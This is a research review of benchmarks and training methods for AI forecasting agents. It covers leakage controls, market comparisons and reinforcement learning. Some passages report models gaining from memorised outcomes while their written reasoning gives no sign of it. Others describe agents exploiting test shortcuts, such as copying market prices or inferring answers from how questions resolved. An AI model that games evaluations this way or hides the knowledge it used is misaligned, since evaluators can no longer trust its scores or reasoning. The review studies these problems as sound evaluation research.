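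The ranking of search results is a remaining weakness. El Lahib and colleagues explain that RetroSearch takes its ranking from a live Google search and then returns only the pages in its collection. The agent therefore reads old text, but in an order that may reflect what became important later.

The timing also has to be right. Liptay and colleagues removed 82 of an initial 1,499 questions, some because the dates on which researchers wrote the question, captured the pages and determined the outcome were inconsistent, and others because the answer was already knowable when the question was posed.

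A frozen collection can also lack a page that the agent would have found on the live web. When an agent gets a question badly wrong, Liptay and colleagues can't always tell whether the decisive information was missing from the collection or the agent failed to use it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues more broadly that frozen collections restrict an agent's tools and cut it off from most of the web.

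### Date gates

Collections of dated news articles are more flexible, because researchers can choose any forecast date within the period the articles cover. The program then hides all later articles with a date gate, a rule it applies to every query. In *FutureSim*, which has 7.36 million articles, the agent can't search the web or open folders of articles from after the simulated date. Ye and colleagues' system checks the date when the agent searches and again when it opens an article.

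Blocking articles dated after a cutoff works only if the dates are reliable. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found declared publication dates from 1995 to 2029 in a collection gathered in 2024 and 2025 by a crawler, a program that saves web pages. They therefore used the crawl date, when the crawler saved the page, because the saved text can't contain anything that happened later, whatever date the publisher gave it. None of the 10,000 retrieved articles they checked broke the cutoff.

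Crawl dates have a drawback too, because if the crawler reaches an article a week after publication, the agent gets the news a week late. *Forecast-Dojo* and Ye and colleagues both use the date in the page's metadata and rely on the crawl date only if there is none. That avoids the delay, but it could let through an article that a newspaper published on 10 November and rewrote before the crawler saved it on the 20th.

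Most gates also filter articles by whole days. Suppose the agent makes its forecast at 9 a.m. on 14 November, and the two governments announce a ceasefire at 6 p.m. that day. The gate in Ye and colleagues' system admits every article dated on or before the forecast date, so the agent could read the announcement nine hours early. If the gate excluded the whole day, the agent would miss that morning's news, which a live forecaster would have had.

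Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, acknowledge that their gate can miss leaks within a day. Half a day of later news can reveal the outcome of talks that are about to end, though it hardly matters for a question about next year's election.

Data series need a further precaution, because their publishers revise old values. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures. An agent with a forecast date in 2000 could request only figures from before then and still receive corrected numbers that nobody had at the time. Murphy's data tools have the same limitation.

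Finally, a dated collection still needs a way to rank articles. A language model trained on later news may rank them with hindsight, as Google seems to. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older model or simple word matching, though either may return worse results.

### What the model already knows

None of these measures helps if the model learned the outcome in training. Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 past questions, first without search. GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 52.7% when they removed every question whose forecasting period began before the model's training cutoff in August 2025.

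The published percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that GPT-5.4 had answered about 83% of the 65 removed questions correctly. Some of the removed questions may have been easier, but the 30-point gap between the two groups suggests that the model had memorized many of the outcomes. When it could search a dated collection, its accuracy on the remaining 55 questions rose to 67.3%. If the 65 questions had been kept, its accuracy without search would have appeared higher than its real accuracy with search.

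Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using about 200 questions that had resolved before every model's training cutoff and about 276 that had resolved after. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions, and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

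To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, the models scored similarly (0.23 for DeepSeek and 0.21 for GPT-5.1), so DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions probably came from having some of the outcomes in its training data.

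Reading the models' written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this kind of leakage. With the instruction in place, more than 98% of that reasoning contained no reference to later events, but the models' scores still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained specifically to reason referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger remaining gap.

The safest approach is to use only questions from after the model's training cutoff, but developers' stated cutoffs aren't precise. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They note that this could have been a good guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

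The prompt that a company adds to its chatbot can also contain news. Claude's reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

A model's release date is a firmer limit, because its developers can't have trained it on events that hadn't happened yet. But it leaves few questions for testing new models. For a model released in November 2026, only questions from the last few weeks would qualify.

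Frozen collections therefore go out of date as newer models are trained. Liptay and colleagues' questions are from October 2025, and the four models they compared all had earlier training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge when it forecast the same questions. The benchmark was no longer a fair test for that model, even though the saved pages had not changed.

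### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose a researcher in 2026 builds a test from questions that have already resolved, and one of them is "Will humans find alien life before 2040?" The agent can infer that the answer is Yes without any evidence about aliens, because the question couldn't have resolved No before 2040.

The clue can also point to No. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question that someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a set of resolved questions from 2025, the answer must be No.

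Short deadlines cause the same problem. If a researcher collects resolved questions on 20 November, the set can include "Will a ceasefire be in force before 1 December?" only if a ceasefire has already begun. Suppose there are 100 such questions about different wars, and 10 ceasefires have begun by the 20th. The test set will contain only those 10 questions, all with the answer Yes, although only about 15 of the 100 may resolve Yes by the deadline.

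Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in published data. At least 3.8% of the questions in the 2024 test set of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another set. An agent can exploit the pattern only if it realises that it is being tested on resolved questions, but a capable model may well guess that.

The remedy is to include a question only if the researcher could have confirmed any possible answer by the time they built the test. This usually means waiting until the deadline has passed, even if the event happened early.

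Questions that researchers write from news articles after the event have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set includes the question of whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that in advance. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions in this set correctly.

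They argue that a high score can't be trusted while such shortcuts are available, but they don't claim that the shortcuts explain any particular system's score.

### Copied forecasts and lucky bets

An agent can also do well without seeing the outcome by copying other people's forecasts. If it finds the market price for a question, it can match the market without doing any research. Wang and colleagues therefore block prediction-market sites in their tests, as do Alur and colleagues. For ambitious benchmarks, Paleka and colleagues instead suggest showing every agent the market price and measuring how much each agent improves on it.

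Luck is harder to remove, because many questions from one period depend on the same events. For example, a test might have a forecast date in September 2024 and many political questions about 2025. Suppose each event has an 80% chance if the Republicans win the presidential election and a 20% chance if the Democrats win. An agent that considers the election a toss-up should answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. An agent that assumes a Republican victory answers 80%. Its expected score is 0.16 if the Republicans win and 0.52 if the Democrats win, for an average of 0.34.

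The second agent is the worse forecaster, but half the time it beats the first by a wide margin. When researchers compare many agents on a single period, the winner may well have won through a lucky assumption. Adding more questions from the same period doesn't solve this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that no single election affects all the results.

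Liptay and colleagues' questions cover many subjects, but all are about the last months of 2025. A difference of 0.004 that is statistically clear on those questions might not hold on questions about another period.

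## Is the better forecast due to research, judgment or training?

An agent can forecast better because it finds better evidence or because it turns the same evidence into a better probability. Training a model on forecasting questions can improve either skill. The Brier score combines these effects, so to separate them researchers have to hold one part of the process fixed while they change another.

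### Forecasting without search

The crudest way to measure how much research contributes is to remove search. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search on open prediction markets. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than the 0.25 the system would have scored by answering 50% every time.

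These 64 markets probably make search look more valuable than it usually is. When a market closes within days, it is often because something has just happened, and a news search tends to find it. For the larger set of open markets, the researchers scored each forecast against the market price instead of the outcome. The scores were 0.052 with search and 0.091 without, a much smaller ratio than for the 64 markets.

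On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the difference was smaller still. The score without search was 0.1230. With search, it depended on the search provider (the paper doesn't name the two it compares) and on who chose the queries:

| | Three queries written in advance | Agent's own queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |
| Provider B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |

Letting the agent choose its own queries improved the score by about 0.003 with either provider, and switching from provider B to provider A improved it by about 0.004. Alur and colleagues suspect that A did better because it answers the query directly, while B returns web pages that contain little relevant text. The weakest combination scored barely better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't help.

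The age of the model's knowledge probably matters too. The training data of OpenAI's o3, the main model in these experiments, ends in May 2024. The model was about two months out of date for the ForecastBench questions, but one with the same cutoff would have been 15 months out of date for the live markets.

Market prices can hide the value of search, because a price already summarises a lot of news. In the live test, the researchers therefore left prices out of the prompt and blocked the websites of the most popular prediction markets. They also measured the effect of showing the price, on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets:

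| | No search | Agent's own search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Showing the price to the model that couldn't search closed about 42% of the gap between the two versions. But the price alone scored 0.096, so this model would have scored better by giving the price as its forecast.

On a harder set of 322 markets from spring 2025, the market price was more accurate than the complete system, scoring 0.111 against 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. The system's research therefore seems to have added some information that the price lacked.

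### Giving every model the same research

Removing search shows that research matters, but not which models are good at it. To test how well models research, Liptay and colleagues used their 1,417 questions from October 2025. Four models first did their own research in the frozen web collection. The researchers then gave all four the same research summaries, allowed no further searching, and asked for a probability and a brief rationale.

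| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research | Refinement, own → supplied | Calibration error, own → supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.073 → 0.061 | 0.005 → 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.067 → 0.069 | 0.012 → 0.012 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.057 → 0.068 | 0.010 → 0.026 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.039 → 0.056 | 0.003 → 0.020 |

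(Grok's score with its own research covers only 1,300 questions, because of technical failures.)

Opus led Gemini by 0.012 when each did its own research and trailed it by 0.012 when both read the summaries. So Opus's lead can't come simply from being better at judging any evidence it sees. Liptay and colleagues conclude that Opus finds information in its own research that the summaries lack.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Opus may do better with full articles than with a summary, or searching and taking notes may improve its reasoning. The summaries also came from the live web, while the agents searched a frozen collection. A cleaner experiment would have Opus and Gemini each forecast from the pages the other chose.

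Refinement rose for the other three models when they were given research summaries, so the summaries probably contained more useful information than these agents had found themselves. GPT-5.4's refinement rose a lot, but its Brier score got worse because its calibration error more than doubled. The researchers don't know why calibration got worse. Perhaps a tidy summary leaves out doubts that an agent would come across in its own reading.

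A detailed prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 when it was given the research. Opus scored 0.131 with or without the prompt when it did its own research. The best single-model score in the study therefore came from a model that did no research of its own, though its lead over Opus, 0.002, is too small to mean much.

The researchers also ran the older Gemini 3.0 Pro with the same summaries and detailed prompt, and it scored 0.138. Since only the model changed, the improvement to 0.129 must come from judgment in the broad sense, including any background knowledge the newer model used in reading the summaries. This improvement was slightly smaller than the one from the prompt.

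### Judging how uncertain a number is

Numerical questions test how well a forecaster judges the range of outcomes the evidence leaves open, which yes/no questions test less directly. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. One of the 1,000 questions was how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025. The models answered from memory, with some background information, or as agents that could search a collection of about 320,000 news articles.

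Even with search, every model's ranges were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro's contained the answer 79.1% of the time, GPT-5.4's 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2's only 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000.

A model could reach 90% by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the benchmark also uses a score that penalises width. For a 90% range from l to u and a true value y, the score is

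log u − log l + 20 × (the distance from log y to the nearest end of the range, if y lies outside it).

Lower scores are better. The silver deficit turned out to be 117.6 million ounces, so a range of 100 to 150 would score 0.41. A range of 120 to 150 would score 0.63 because, although narrower, it just misses the answer. Because the score uses logarithms, a 2% miss adds the same penalty whether the answer is 50 or 50 million.

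Search helped the open models GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. The strongest models gained less, which suggests that missing information holds weaker models back more. But the background articles date from January to August 2025 and the answers from September 2025 to January 2026, so strong models may have had little to find.

There is better evidence that judgment limits the strong models. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the 90% target out of the agents' prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the answer fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and Opus 4.6's share fell from 73.6% to 67.0%. Both versions had the same search tool, so a few words about the desired confidence affected how often the ranges were right.

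The agents' ranges contained the answer about 86% of the time after one round of searching, but only 65% after five. Agents probably search longer on harder questions, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, so the number of searches mostly reflects difficulty, and the drop doesn't show that searching makes forecasts worse.

### What strong tournament bots have in common

Tournaments test many more combinations of model and scaffold than any laboratory does, but nobody assigns them at random. In spring 2026, Metaculus partly addressed this problem by running 65 in-house bots with the same prompt. It ranked them by peer score, which is positive when a forecast beats the average of its competitors.

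The bot with GPT-5.1 on high reasoning effort led with 11.3, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and the older o3 with 8.5. The leader's 95% interval, 7.2 to 15.5, overlaps with those of the other three. The base model clearly matters across the field, but 300 questions aren't enough to rank the best few.

The choice of research sources appeared to make little difference. Eleven of the bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and Metaculus found that the differences between their scores could be noise. These bots received their news before they began to reason, so the result may not apply to agents that search repeatedly.

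For the bots that outside developers built, Metaculus compared survey answers with results. It tested 33 features on up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. These are some of the correlations with the average peer score:

| Feature | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
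| Reads web pages directly (scraping) | +0.33 | 0.032 |
| More hours of development | +0.32 | 0.039 |
| Researches sub-questions | +0.24 | 0.129 |
| More research sources | +0.19 | 0.230 |
| Estimates base rates explicitly | +0.02 | 0.907 |
| Combines several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |
| Pushes forecasts away from 50% by formula | −0.30 | 0.055 |

None of the 33 correlations was significant after a correction for testing so many features. Four had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce one or two on average. Some of these features may therefore matter, but the survey isn't enough to identify which.

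Even a real correlation could have another cause. Developers who put in more hours may also have picked GPT-5.4 and built a web scraper. A bot that checks similar markets may do well because it copies their prices. The negative correlation for combining forecasts is surprising, since controlled tests consistently favor averaging. It most likely reflects other differences between the bots.

Metaculus concluded from an earlier survey of 39 developers in the fall 2025 tournament that the scaffold matters much more once everybody uses a frontier model. The results of its own fixed-prompt bots fit this, since one won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025 but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. The newer models in the outside developers' bots may explain part of that decline.

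Combining bots helps up to a point. Against the professional forecasters, the best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because each added bot was weaker than the last, though the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Liptay and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they averaged four agent runs, two with Opus and one each with Gemini and GPT-5.4. The average scored 0.125 on 1,367 questions, better than the 0.130 each Opus run scored alone, even though Gemini and GPT-5.4 were both worse than Opus.

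### Training on another model's traces

Prompts and scaffolds leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train it to forecast. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on recorded traces. A stronger agent researches a set of questions, and the model learns to predict the text of those runs, including the thoughts, tool calls and final probabilities.

*Forecast-Dojo* trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded runs by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training questions covered 1,028 events between August 2025 and February 2026. The paper then tested the smaller model on 230 events from March to May 2026.

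| | Before training | After training | Equal probability on every option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.924 | 0.749 | 0.771 |
| Brier score, yes/no questions | 0.704 | 0.539 | 0.500 |
| Most likely option correct | 34.8% | 42.8% | 22.9% |
| Tool calls per forecast | 1.4 | 3.7 | – |

These scores use the summed version of the Brier formula. Before training, the model did much worse than a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. After training, it did slightly better than that forecaster overall but still worse on yes/no questions. It picked the right option almost twice as often as chance, so its poor Brier score must come largely from overconfidence.

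The trained model made more than twice as many tool calls, so imitation changed how it searches. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of those extra calls from that of better probability estimates. Imitation can also teach the smaller model the larger one's mistakes along with its good habits.

### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning uses the outcomes of past questions instead of another model's example. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air this way in *ALPHABET*, with these steps:

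1. The agent researches the same question 16 times, with access only to news from up to the chosen forecast date.
2. The program gives each forecast a Brier score based on the real outcome, and adds a penalty if the output has the wrong format.
3. It compares each run's score with the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text of better-than-average runs becomes more likely, and the text of worse runs less likely.

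The program repeats this for many questions and several dates per question. Training used the same 1,028 events as the fine-tuning experiment. On the 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on high effort (0.624). On questions from FutureX, it improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

Ye and colleagues then ran the kind of swap that would settle the question about Opus. They saved the search results and articles that the model had collected before and after training, and gave both sets to four "readers", models that couldn't search.

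| Reader | No evidence | Evidence from the untrained agent | Evidence from the trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did better with the trained agent's evidence, by 0.011 to 0.016, so training improved the research. But when both had the same evidence, the trained reader beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Roughly four-fifths of the total improvement in this test came from better judgment.

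The trained model was also 0.035 better when it saw only the question, so some of its better judgment has little to do with reading evidence. It may have learned more sensible default probabilities.

Most earlier reinforcement learning for forecasting did not train models to do research. Ye and colleagues include in this group OpenForecaster, which Chandak and colleagues published in December 2025, and 2026 work by Mantic, the company whose bot finished fourth in the spring 2026 tournament. Both projects trained the model to forecast from evidence collected beforehand.

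Training a model on questions that come with supplied passages can affect how it searches later. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method on 52,183 questions generated from news articles, with up to five passages of text per question. When they then gave the model search tools, it made 8.3 calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before training. Its Brier score improved on FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.583, but got worse on the *Forecast-Dojo* questions, from 0.731 to 0.765.

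That comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenForecaster. The method trains a model to give one answer and a confidence level, so Ye and colleagues had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. The original system might also do better than their version of it.

### How much can one outcome teach?

A run may contain dozens of searches and many thousands of words, but it gets only one score, based on the outcome. That score also depends on luck. Suppose the true chance of a ceasefire is 27%, and four runs give forecasts of 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. The table shows how much better each run's Brier score is than the group's average. If the number is positive, training makes the run's text more likely.

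| Forecast | If there's no ceasefire | If there's a ceasefire | Average over many such questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +0.145 | −0.255 | +0.037 |
| 30% | +0.095 | −0.105 | +0.041 |
| 50% | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.011 |
| 60% | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.067 |

If a ceasefire happens, training reinforces the worst forecast most strongly. Over many similar questions, the 30% forecast gets the largest average reward because it is closest to 27%. A model therefore learns very little from a single outcome, and may learn the wrong lesson, but it can learn to give good probabilities from many.

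This works only if the training method keeps the rewards in proportion. GRPO, the standard method that Ye and colleagues build on, also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In this example, the scores vary more if there is a ceasefire, so the division shrinks those rewards more, and the rare Yes outcomes have too little effect on training. The 20% forecast then gets the largest average reward, and the model learns to be overconfident.

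Ye and colleagues saw this happen in training. At the same point in two otherwise identical runs, the model trained with the division had a Brier score of 0.763, and the one trained without it had 0.673. Invalid answers caused part of the gap, but a difference remained when the researchers compared only valid forecasts. The two models picked the right option about equally often, so the researchers would have missed the problem if they had measured only accuracy.

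The training program applies the same reward to everything the agent wrote in a run, including clever searches, useless ones and the final probability, so even a fair reward doesn't separate the steps that helped from those that didn't. An agent might give a ceasefire too high a probability because it misread "in force" as "announced". If the ceasefire takes effect in time anyway, training reinforces the misreading along with the rest of the run.

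Over enough questions, careless reading will hurt the score more often than it helps, so training should discourage it. A rarer mistake, such as overlooking a rule that excludes pauses under 72 hours, may not come up often enough among 1,028 events for training to correct it. Training improved judgment more than research, perhaps because the final probability determines the score directly, while a search affects it only through what the agent does afterwards.

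A model learns more from each outcome when it trains on several forecast dates per event. Using several dates instead of one lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The extra dates let the model practise with less evidence and more time left, although they add no new outcomes. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

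Ye and colleagues also trained a version that carries a notebook from one date to the next, and it did slightly worse (0.630). Each date's reward applies only to what the agent wrote on that date, so the agent gets no reward for writing a note that helps a week later. They suggest passing some of the later reward back to the notes, but haven't tried it yet.

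## What happens to the forecast as new evidence arrives?

Suppose an agent puts the chance of a ceasefire between Ardania and Velmark at 27% on 14 November, and somebody asks it the same question a week later. Now nine days remain before the question closes instead of sixteen, there is another week of news to consider, and some of what the agent read the first time is out of date.

The right forecast may still be 27%. The shorter window makes a ceasefire before the deadline less likely, but if Ardania's parliament has brought its vote forward, the two changes might cancel out. An agent that accounts for both changes then gives the same forecast as one that copies 27% from its old notes, and a reader can tell them apart only from their traces. If later changes don't cancel out, the copied forecast will be wrong.

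Search results change quickly too. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, ran searches on 150 prediction-market questions every two days in September 2026. In the second round, 71% of the pages were new, and more than 40% were new in every later round. Many of the new pages presumably repeat old facts, but an agent can't tell which ones do without looking at them.

### The same event at several dates

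*Forecast-Dojo* collects several forecasts per question, on the same fixed dates for every model, whereas most benchmarks collect only one. Its test set contains 230 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026, of which 40 are yes/no questions and 190 have several options. At each date, the agent can search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, limited to those published on or before that date.

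A program chooses the forecast dates for each event:

1. It leaves out the last two days before the market closes.
2. It takes the square root of the number of remaining days and rounds it. An event with 25 days gets five dates. The minimum is three and the maximum is ten.
3. It divides the period into that many equal parts and picks one day from each, favouring days when the market price moved a lot or newspapers published more than usual.

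This produces 797 combinations of event and date. Twelve models forecast each one four times in three set-ups: without tools, with tools and a fresh start at every date, and with tools plus a notebook from the previous date.

All 12 models did better with tools than without them, even when they started from scratch each time. The scores use the summed Brier formula, under which lower is better and equal probabilities on every option score 0.771. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.762 to 0.603. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, improved from 0.650 to 0.554, while market prices scored 0.498.

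The researchers then divided each event's dates into early, middle and late thirds. These are the average Brier scores for the first and last:

| | Early | Late | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | about 0.769 | about 0.769 | about 0 |
| Tools, fresh start | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Tools and notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

The models without tools knew the date, but knowing that the deadline was closer didn't help them by itself. That may be because most of the questions have several options, and a closer deadline doesn't always make one of them more likely.

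The agents with tools clearly got better as events unfolded, but they fell further behind the market. The gap grew from 0.073 to 0.168.

### Which forecasts improved?

To find out whether new evidence explained the improvement, the researchers counted the facts in the agents' notebooks. For each pair of consecutive dates, they counted only facts dated between the two. For each model, they used the other models' notebooks, so that its own note-taking couldn't affect the count.

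In the quarter of cases with the least new evidence (fewer than about 1.5 new facts per notebook), the Brier score of agents that started from scratch improved by only 0.007 from one date to the next. In the quarter of cases with the most new evidence (about four or more facts), it improved by 0.071. Forecasts without tools barely changed in either group.

Models that recorded more new facts tended to improve more over an event. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation with improvement was 0.74 for new facts recorded, 0.49 for articles opened and 0.31 for searches. The 0.74 falls to 0.60 if the scoring ignores typographic differences in option names. Twelve models is also a very small sample, and a capable model may both take better notes and forecast better for other reasons.

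The individual models' results suggest that the number of searches isn't what matters most. With a fresh start, GPT-5.4 made about 90 research calls per forecast and scored 0.586, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 23 and scored 0.589.

Tao and colleagues found no such improvement over time. Scores for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stayed roughly flat as the event approached. But the questions were different. They all closed within 14 days, and more than half of the forecasts were about sports results, where the last week of news may add little. The models also couldn't search for themselves, and instead read the results of queries that another model had planned in advance.

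*Forecast-Dojo* includes an event only if its archive contains enough evidence for an informed forecast, which probably also makes improvement more likely. An agent that follows a question for weeks may therefore improve its forecast a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether useful news appears and whether the agent can find it.

### Why the market isn't an equal opponent

Traders can use anything they know, while the agents have only the archive. A trader might follow social media, pay for sales data, or read a local-language website that no English news collection includes. The growing gap therefore doesn't prove that agents reason worse than traders about the same news.

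One question in Tao and colleagues' test was about an album's first-week sales. All four search services returned projections of at most 46,000 units, but the market gave a 99% probability to more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000, but even careful reasoning from those projections could not have justified a 99% forecast.

A model given the outcomes reviewed the forecasts that trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the forecaster hadn't seen as to misreading. Hindsight may make a missing fact look more decisive than it was, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

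*Forecast-Dojo* also selects events in a way that favours the market. It includes an event only if the price of the option that eventually won rose, on net, by at least a fifth of its total movement, or if the total movement was at least 50 percentage points. This removes events in which traders drifted slightly away from the right answer. Some of the market's improvement from 0.597 to 0.438 must come from this filter.

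The market price is still a useful target because it shows that somebody could make a better forecast at the time. But it doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the information, failed to use it, or never had access to it.

### When search helps and when it hurts

*TimeSeek* tests ten models on 150 yes/no markets from Kalshi, with and without web search. Each model forecasts at five points in the market's life: just after it opens, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and just before it closes. The models don't see the price. Their skill score is

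1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score),

so a positive number means that the model beat the market. These are the scores of three of the better models with search:

| Model | Opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |

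Four of the ten models beat the market at the opening, when few people may have traded, and none did at the close.

A model's skill score can fall even when its forecasts improve, if the market's forecasts improve more. Suppose the model's Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.11 while the market's improves from 0.20 to 0.06. The model's skill score then falls from +0.10 to −0.83.

Caution also makes scores much worse when a question is close to resolving. If an event is almost certain and then happens, a 99% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 90% forecast scores 0.01, a hundred times as much. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found this caution even in models that could see the market price. For outcomes that happened, the models usually gave a lower probability than the price implied. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price than Llama 4 Scout, which rarely gave probabilities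 near 100%.

Search improved every model's overall score in *TimeSeek*, but it made the score worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and stage. Three of the six were at the opening, and none were just before the close. This makes sense if there is often little useful news when a market opens, and the model reads speculation instead. The subject mattered even more:

| Subject | Models that search helped | Average change in skill score |
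| --- | --- | --- |
| Macroeconomics | 10 of 10 | +0.96 |
| Sports | 10 of 10 | +0.39 |
| Financial markets | 5 of 10 | +0.07 |
| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) but did far worse with it (−0.484).

The paper uses only 30 markets per subject and gives no confidence intervals, so the small average differences could easily be due to chance. The searches also ran on the live web with a date filter, which often lets later information through. This leakage would make search look better than it is, so the gains in macroeconomics and sports may be overstated, but it can't easily explain why search hurt on politics.

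An agent may do better by relying more on its own view early on and more on the market price later. When Opus 4.5 disagreed with the price by more than 20 points on a market near 50%, the outcome favored its side of the price 81% of the time. On markets that traders considered nearly settled, the outcome favored its side only 20% of the time. These figures come from 68 and 81 forecasts, many of which may concern the same markets at different stages, so they are too uncertain to rely on yet.

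### The belief notebook

An agent that starts afresh at every date has to repeat most of its research. *Forecast-Dojo* avoids this with a belief notebook, which the agent writes at the end of one forecast and receives at the start of the next. It contains the current probabilities, a few open questions and a list of facts. On the ceasefire question, one fact might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
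| --- | --- |
| Claim | Velmark's government has accepted the draft |
| Supports | Yes |
| Rules out | – |
| Date of the evidence | 13 November |
| Status | Active |
| Note | From Reuters; two other newspapers repeat the same report |

The agent isn't allowed to delete facts from its notebook. If Velmark withdraws its acceptance, the agent adds that as a new fact and marks the old one "superseded". Everything outside the notebook, including the agent's searches and reasoning, disappears between dates.

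The notebook cut research costs for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24%. GPT-5.5's average cost per forecast fell by a third, from $5.85 to $3.90. Almost all of the saving came after the first date, and it was largest when little had happened since the previous forecast.

With the notebook, the Brier score improved for six of the 12 models and got worse for the other six. Some of the improvements had little to do with better judgment, because four of the six models that improved also gave noticeably fewer unusable answers, which the researchers score as equal probabilities on every option. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.554 to 0.546, but on questions where it gave a usable answer both with and without the notebook, its scores were practically the same.

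Tao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash with several kinds of memory and compared the results, using the same new evidence each time. The Brier scores below are for yes/no questions, averaged over all dates.

| What the model keeps | Brier score | Average change between dates | Size relative to the market's changes | Same direction as the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes, last forecast and rationale | 0.228 | 4.5 points | 0.76 | 59% |
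| Last forecast and rationale | 0.232 | 4.9 points | 0.83 | 59% |
| All earlier evidence, to reread | 0.232 | 5.9 points | 0.91 | 49% |
| Nothing | 0.237 | 8.4 points | 1.24 | 50% |

The forecast moved almost twice as much without memory as with notes, and it moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. Some of that movement is probably ordinary variation between runs, which a record of the last forecast helps reduce. Rereading all the evidence was not clearly more accurate than keeping notes, and it used twice as many input tokens.

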